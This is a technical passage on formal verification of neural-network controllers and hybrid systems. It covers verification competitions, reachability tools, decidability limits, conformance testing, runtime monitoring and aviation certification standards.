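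Open-loop methods can handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which programs have to prove or refute properties of networks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, 186 of which concerned the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Its largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again.

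One entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling. It evaluates a network at many spread-out inputs, uses an optimiser to push the most extreme results further, and reports that the property holds if these stay within the limits. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Unsound methods are risky in this contest because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. SobolBox came 12th, but it attempted only 11 of the 30 groups of problems, so we can't tell from its rank how often it was wrong.

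The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one tool could receive full marks for proving a property while another received full marks for an input that violated it only within the tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample overrules a proof only if it violates the exact property when the organisers rerun the network.

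A few of the contest's problems are relevant to closed loops. One group concerns neural certificates for control systems. The certificates' conditions apply to individual states, so tools built for single networks can check them.

### Controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition

The yearly ARCH competition includes a category for neural networks that control a moving system. Its networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows the results Sasaki and colleagues report for three of the four tools on some of the problems, with computing time in seconds. "Width" is the size of the initial set along each state variable that can vary, and a dash means the report gives no result.

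| Problem | Width of the initial set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car driving to a target, 10 s | 0.05 (position), 0.01 (angle, speed) | Proof (8) | Proof (11) | Proof (7) |
| Rotating rigid body, 3 s | 0.01 in six variables | Proof (5) | Proof (3) | Proof (7) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, 1 s | 0.3 in four | Unknown | Proof (67) | Proof (825) |
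| Double pendulum, more robust controller, 0.4 s | 0.3 in four | Violation (6) | Violation (1) | Violation (0.4) |
| Airplane, 2 s | 1 in six | Violation (7) | Violation (6) | Violation (2) |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 0.8 in six | Proof (33) | Proof (3,466) | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 36 (position), 0.56 (velocity) | Unknown | – | Unknown |

Most of the proofs cover only a small range of starting states. The rotating body starts within a range of 0.01 in each of six variables. Covering a range of 1 in each variable would take 10¹² boxes of that size, or roughly 100,000 years of computing at about three seconds per box. Larger boxes might also work, but the results don't show how large.

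For the quadrotor, simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach couldn't prove it. The proof succeeded only after the initial set was shrunk from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for the full set, though CROWN-Reach needed to split it into 1,024 parts. The controller was therefore correct, as the simulations had suggested, and JuliaReach's over-approximation was too loose to prove it.

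No tool has settled the full docking problem, in which the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach found a proof for half the range of starting velocities in each direction, which is a quarter of the initial set. Most tools also failed to verify a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must compute the network's output and the resulting motion 500 times to cover ten seconds, and each round can add error. CORA verified this system only with each of the four starting ranges cut to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the initial set's volume.

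The way engineers train a controller can make a proof much easier. In one problem, two networks were each trained to steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

The competition also includes a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots on climbing and descending. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, and the aircraft must never come within 100 feet of each other vertically over ten one-second steps. There are four possible initial climb rates. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools consider only fixed rules for choosing it. When the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest, CORA finds violations for three of the climb rates and proves the fourth safe. Those violations also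 break the full requirement, but the proof for the fourth climb rate covers only pilots who follow that rule.

A verdict can also depend on how a tool models time. In a single-pendulum problem, the network updates the motor's torque every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the angle stays in the required range. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously. It found a violation, and a simulation from a corner of the initial set also fails. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the continuous motion with Euler steps, and the requirement fails in that version too. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different closed loops.

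### Methods that prove more

Many tools introduce error by calculating a range for the network's output and then a range for the motion, without keeping track of how the two are related. Suppose a car steers left only when it is too far to the right. A program that keeps only separate ranges has to allow for a car that is already on the left and still steers left. CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, instead expresses its bounds as linear functions of the initial state and carries them through the network and the motion together. When the bounds are too loose, it either divides the range of a state variable or handles the cases where a particular neuron is on and off separately.

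Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 competition. Eight of the requirements hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them while CORA proved five. CLIPPER took half a second on a car-following problem that took CORA a minute, but it took 105 seconds on one of the robot problems, where CORA took 7. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the slower result to CLIPPER's use of boxes to enclose the reachable states, because boxes overestimate a set more as it rotates (the wrapping effect). None of the six tools in the comparison solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

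Another approach, described in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), is to calculate forwards from the initial set for most of the horizon and backwards from the unsafe set for the last few steps. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also avoids all the backward sets. Backward steps take a lot of computation because many different states can lead to the same next state through a neural network. But they replace the final forward steps, where errors have had the longest to build up.

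Whether the combined method saves time depends on the problem. Each requirement had two parts, reaching a target and avoiding unsafe states, and the combined method needs a separate calculation for each. For a simple car with the largest of three controllers, the combined method took 793 seconds for both parts, compared with 2,928 for forward calculation alone. On an easier problem, a cart with a rotating weight, it took 17 to 26 seconds, while forward calculation took 2 to 3. On the rotating body, it took about twice as long as forward calculation.

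Engineers can also change the controller until they can prove it safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) train controllers that give a constant output within each cell of a grid, which has the same advantage as Bak and Tran's rounding. Their program ReachECO calculates sets of possible states forwards in time. When a set might enter the unsafe set, the program looks for a different action in that cell. If no action helps, it tries to change the action one step earlier. It then repeats the forward calculation, so a successful repair ends with a proof.

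They applied ReachECO to three docking controllers of their own, using an initial set that contains the competition's. Before any repair, they also ran 1,000 random simulations of each controller from that set.

| Controller | Safe runs out of 1,000, before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 1,000 | None | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 759 | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

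The three proofs cover the spacecraft's whole approach to docking, which takes more than 850 steps. They don't settle the competition's problem, which uses a different controller. All 1,000 random runs of that controller from the same initial set were safe, but 4.8% of runs from a wider circle of starting positions failed.

Random runs showed no difference between the first two controllers. The first needed changes before the program could prove it safe, and the second needed none. Needing changes doesn't show the first controller was unsafe, because the overlap may have been spurious.

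Kresse and colleagues faced the same uncertainty with a simulated car that had to steer between two obstacles. A thousand random runs produced no collisions, but the set calculation showed a possible collision after three steps. They couldn't tell whether the runs had missed a rare failure or the computed set was too large. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs almost never visited, and had a provably safe controller 42 seconds after starting.

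## What limits set-based proofs

The proofs that ReachECO produced cover every starting state in the initial set, including those that no simulation run tried. Set-based analysis can guarantee safety where simulation can't, but only if the program reaches a verdict and the equations match the machine. Even better programs won't always reach a verdict, because no general method exists for some classes of safety question.

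### A hybrid system that imitates a computer

A problem is *decidable* if some program stops with the right answer for every input. Safety over unlimited time is not decidable for hybrid systems in general. The proof uses a *counter machine*, a simple computer with a fixed list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or chooses the next instruction based on whether a counter is 0. Such a machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every computation, whether it will stop.

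Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, imitate a counter machine with a few clocks and one variable z that can run at two speeds, like a tank that fills at either of two rates. Each clock returns to 0 when it reaches 4, so the system works in four-second cycles. One clock, c, stores a counter. At the start of a cycle it reads 2 if the counter is 0, 1 if the counter is 1, 0.5 if the counter is 2, and so on. Adding 1 to the counter therefore means halving c. If c reads x at the start, this takes two cycles:

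1. Run z at speed 1 and reset it to 0 when c returns to 0. That happens x seconds before the end of the cycle, so z ends the cycle at x.
2. In the next cycle, run z at speed 2, and reset both z and c to 0 when z reaches 8. Since z has to climb 8 − x at speed 2, this takes 4 − x/2 seconds. The cycle has x/2 seconds left, so c ends it at x/2.

Using the two speeds in the opposite order doubles c, which subtracts 1 from the counter. The system tests whether the counter is 0 by checking whether c equals 2. The second counter has its own clock, and the mode of the hybrid system records the current instruction.

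If the unsafe set is the mode for "stop", the hybrid system becomes unsafe exactly when the counter machine stops. A program that could decide the safety of every such system would therefore also solve Turing's halting problem. No variable ever exceeds 8. The unlimited memory is in the ever finer digits of c, which is about two billionths of a second once the counter reaches 30.

### Which systems are decidable

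The construction depends on z changing speed without a reset. Henzinger and colleagues prove that safety is decidable for *initialized rectangular automata*, which obey two restrictions. First, each variable's rate stays within a fixed range in each mode, and the variable resets whenever that range changes. Second, the system never compares two variables. Dropping either restriction makes the problem undecidable. Even adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to a system of ordinary clocks makes it undecidable.

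Limiting a proof to a finite time horizon helps less than one might expect, because a system can switch any number of times within it if the gaps between switches keep shrinking. In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues found that whether reachability within a time limit is decidable depends on whether variables can both rise and fall.

| Rectangular system | Unlimited time | Finite horizon |
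|---|---|---|
| Variables reset when their rates change | Decidable | Decidable |
| No resets needed, but no variable ever falls | Undecidable | Decidable |
| No resets needed, variables can rise and fall | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For the middle row, there is a proof that if a mode is reachable within the horizon, some run reaches it with a limited number of switches. Reachability can therefore be written as one large formula that a program can check.

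Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, report that even without switching, polynomial differential equations can imitate any computer if their states can grow without limit. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that for linear systems over a finite horizon, the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. They add that systems of interest to engineers often don't meet the restrictions that make hybrid systems decidable.

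Undecidability means that no single program can settle every case. Individual proofs are still valid, and setting B is still safe forever. A program can search for a proof and a failure at the same time, but on some systems it will run forever without finding either.

### What a little noise changes

Imitating a counter machine requires perfect clocks. An error of a few billionths of a second would corrupt a counter that has reached 30. Many researchers therefore suspected that undecidability would disappear for realistic systems, which always contain some noise.

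Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, prove one version of this. They let the rate of change differ from the equation by up to ε at every moment. A system is *robust* if the states it can reach under every level of noise, however small, are exactly the ones it can reach without noise. For robust systems of several common kinds, safety is decidable, because a program can alternate between two searches:

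1. Follow the noise-free system for longer and longer times, looking for an unsafe state.
2. Assume noise of size 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and check each time whether the noisy system can become unsafe. Noise blurs small differences between states, so a finite grid is enough for each check.

If the system is unsafe, the first search eventually finds a failure. If it is safe and robust, the second search succeeds at some small enough level of noise. If it is safe but not robust, both searches may run forever. The cubic system with starts from −1 to 1 and unsafe states just outside that range is again an example, because any upward push, however weak, moves the trajectory that starts at 1 into the unsafe states.

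Adding noise doesn't make the problem decidable unless the system is also assumed to be robust. Asarin and Bouajjani show that no program can always tell which states a system can reach under every level of noise. The engineer therefore has to know that the system is robust, or accept that the program may never stop.

*Delta-decidability* avoids this by accepting an approximate answer. The engineer chooses a tolerance δ, such as 0.01, and limits the horizon and the number of switches. The program returns either "safe" or "unsafe if we loosen the conditions by δ". Suppose the unsafe set begins at 2 and the highest reachable state is 1.995. Both answers are then correct, and the program may return either. The second answer shows that the margin of safety is at most about δ, which is often reason enough to change the design, though it doesn't prove that the system fails.

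*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) extends the positive results to general hybrid systems and unlimited time. It shows that every true reachability property that is robust has a proof in a particular formal logic, but finding that proof may still take a lot of computation. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc, 2023) shows that if a system tolerates noise that isn't too small, a program needs memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A program using that much memory can still take exponentially long.

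Some definitions of robustness leave safety undecidable. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) show this in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* for a definition under which a run counts only if nearly all runs with slightly different timing are also possible, so isolated trajectories are ignored. Their proof encodes each computation in a bundle of similar trajectories instead of a single one, and the bundle may be as thin as that computation needs.

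Rounding every state to a fixed number of digits can make it harder to decide whether one state ever leads to another. Without rounding, a program can decide this quickly for linear systems that move in steps. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2020) show in *Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding* that when the system rounds its state after each step, this question becomes as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Their proof covers systems in which every independent component of the motion grows or shrinks.

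### Cost and "unknown" verdicts

Even a program that is certain to stop may return "unknown" or take too long. In their survey, Chen and Sankaranarayanan put the practical limit of set propagation at hundreds of variables for linear systems with switches and tens for nonlinear ones. Besides the wrapping effect, a common cause of "unknown" verdicts is that a program does not keep track of how two quantities depend on each other.

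Setting B shows how much this can cost. A crude program calculates the range of x³ − x by treating the two terms separately. When x lies between −0.9 and 0.9, it gets a largest rate of 0.729 + 0.9 = 1.629, as if x could be 0.9 in the first term and −0.9 in the second. If the interval runs from −r to r, its upper end then grows at the rate r³ + r, although the true set never grows. With very short time steps, the interval reaches the unsafe set at the following times:

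| Starts | Time until the computed interval reaches ±1 |
|---|---|
| −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.06 s |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 1.96 s |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 4.26 s |
| −0.001 to 0.001 | 6.56 s |

Making the initial set ten times narrower adds only about 2.3 seconds to the time over which the program can prove the system safe. With six variables, each such gain multiplies the number of pieces needed to cover the original set by a million, which explains why so many benchmark proofs cover only tiny initial sets.

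A better program would calculate the rate at each end of the interval separately and find that neither end moves outwards. The "unknown" verdict therefore depends on the method as well as the system. But nobody has such a fix for every system, and neural-network controllers are particularly difficult. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) notes that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers capable also makes it hard to be confident in them.

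### A proof about equations

Even when a program returns "safe", its proof applies only to the equations, and an engineer still has to connect them to the machine. Dijkstra discussed the same problem for software in *Notes on Structured Programming*. Critics objected that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, which no computer has. He replied that a proof should state which properties of the arithmetic it uses, for example, that adding a positive number never makes a sum smaller. The proof then applies to any computer with those properties.

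He illustrated this with one of his own mistakes. When his team implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they treated two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. This seemed generous to programmers, but they could no longer rely on a basic property of equality, because a could equal b and b could equal c without a equalling c. The team soon reversed the decision.

The advice to demand as little as possible also works for control systems. The barrier certificate for setting B applies to any machine in which x changes continuously and moves towards 0 whenever it is at 0.949 or −0.949, even if the rate isn't exactly x³ − x. Any such machine is safe from every start between −0.9 and 0.9.

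In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no proof could guarantee how a program performs. One can prove what a program does on an abstract machine, he argued, but running it on a physical computer is a causal process, and only experience can show how that process behaves. Ten computer scientists objected in an angry joint letter that specialists had never claimed such a guarantee. John Dobson and Brian Randell agreed that the specialists understood the limits, but thought the field had given the public a different impression. Defenders of verification pointed out that one can also prove properties of compilers and circuit designs, which leaves fewer steps to take on trust.

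Fetzer was right that the last step, from a circuit design to a physical circuit, needs evidence other than proof. Simulation has the same limit, because it also works with equations rather than the physical circuit, so this is no reason to prefer it. But a proof covers all the starting states, and the engineer can list its assumptions and check them one by one.

Several assumptions can fail in setting B:

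- **The dynamics.** If the real destabilising force is 1.3x³, the trajectory from 0.9 moves outwards and reaches 1 after 0.76 seconds. Any force more than about 23% stronger than x³ makes the system unsafe over a long enough horizon.
- **The sensor.** If the sensor always reads 0.2 too low, the controller at 0.9 pushes back with only 0.7. The destabilising force is 0.729, so x grows and eventually passes 1.
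- **The initial set.** The proof covers starts up to 0.9. If an operator switches the machine on at 1.001, the proof no longer applies.

The unsafe set can also be incomplete. A proof that an insulin pump keeps blood sugar below 260 does not rule out low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A pump could stay below that limit by giving far too much insulin.

The verification program may itself be wrong. Many such programs use rounded arithmetic without allowing for the rounding error. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this error can invalidate a proof by finding inputs that broke properties a neural-network verifier had supposedly proved. One protection is to have a small, separate program check every proof. When the theorem prover KeYmaera X was introduced in 2015, users had to trust about 1,700 lines of its code.

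### Checking the model against the machine

*Conformance testing* runs the machine and its model under the same conditions and compares the results. In a 2014 paper, Houssam Abbas, Hans Mittelmann and Georgios Fainekos use two tolerances, one for time and one for output. Two runs are close if each moment of one matches a moment of the other within both tolerances. If every run of the machine stays within ε of some run of the model, and the model stays more than ε from the unsafe set, then the machine is safe. For setting B, ε must be below 0.1.

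A safety proof can transfer from the model to the machine under a weaker condition. In *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, Hendrik Roehm and colleagues check only that the machine's measurements lie inside the model's computed reachable set. If a measurement falls outside, the engineer can add a larger disturbance to the model and repeat the proof.

The proof removes the need to sample the model's starts, but both methods still require the condition to hold for every run of the machine, and the engineer can test only some of them. The machine could match its model everywhere except in a thin tube, like the altered cube. If a thousand random runs all conform, the 3/N rule supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of such runs don't.

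*Runtime monitoring* checks the machine while it operates. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the checks from a model that KeYmaera X has already proved safe. One check tests whether the model allows the change between consecutive measurements. Another tests the controller's decision before the machine acts on it. If a check fails, the machine switches to a simpler backup action. ModelPlex also proves that the checks are correct, so the safety proof covers any step that passes them.

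In setting B, suppose the proof allows disturbances of up to 0.09 in the rate, and the monitor measures x every 0.1 seconds. If x is 0.8 at one measurement, the model allows any value from 0.7605 to 0.7793 at the next. If the real force is 1.3x³, x will be about 0.786, which is outside that range, so the monitor raises an alarm while the system is still far from the unsafe set.

Monitoring avoids the sampling problem because only the current run has to match the model. But the monitor detects a mismatch only after it has begun, so the backup action has to work from whatever state the machine has reached by then. The monitor also relies on sensors, so a sensor that is consistently wrong can cause errors in both the monitor and the controller.

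### How aviation combines proofs and tests

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to test a program against its requirements and, for the most critical software, to measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published a supplement, DO-333, that explains when formal analysis can count as evidence instead.

Under DO-333, formal analysis may replace many manual reviews of requirements, designs and code. It may also replace tests that check a program against its low-level requirements, the detailed ones from which programmers write the code directly. This is allowed only under certain conditions:

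- The method must be sound.
- Developers must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.
- If they analyse the source code, they must show that the result still holds for the compiled program.
- Where proofs replace tests, measuring how much code the tests exercise no longer makes sense. Developers must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code.

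Some tests must still run on the target computer, the hardware that will fly, because formal analysis of a program can't show that the hardware behaves as the analysis assumes. These tests check for problems such as missed deadlines, badly handled interrupts, memory overflows and faults in the connection between software and hardware. DO-178C also lists incorrect behaviour of feedback loops among the errors they should reveal.

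Airbus divided the work this way before DO-333 existed. For some of the A380's critical software, it replaced unit tests with proofs but kept the tests that run the software on its actual hardware.

DO-333 covers only whether the software meets its requirements. Engineers have to analyse the closed loop of software and aircraft to find out whether those requirements keep the aircraft safe, and they have to fly the aircraft to check the model used in that analysis.
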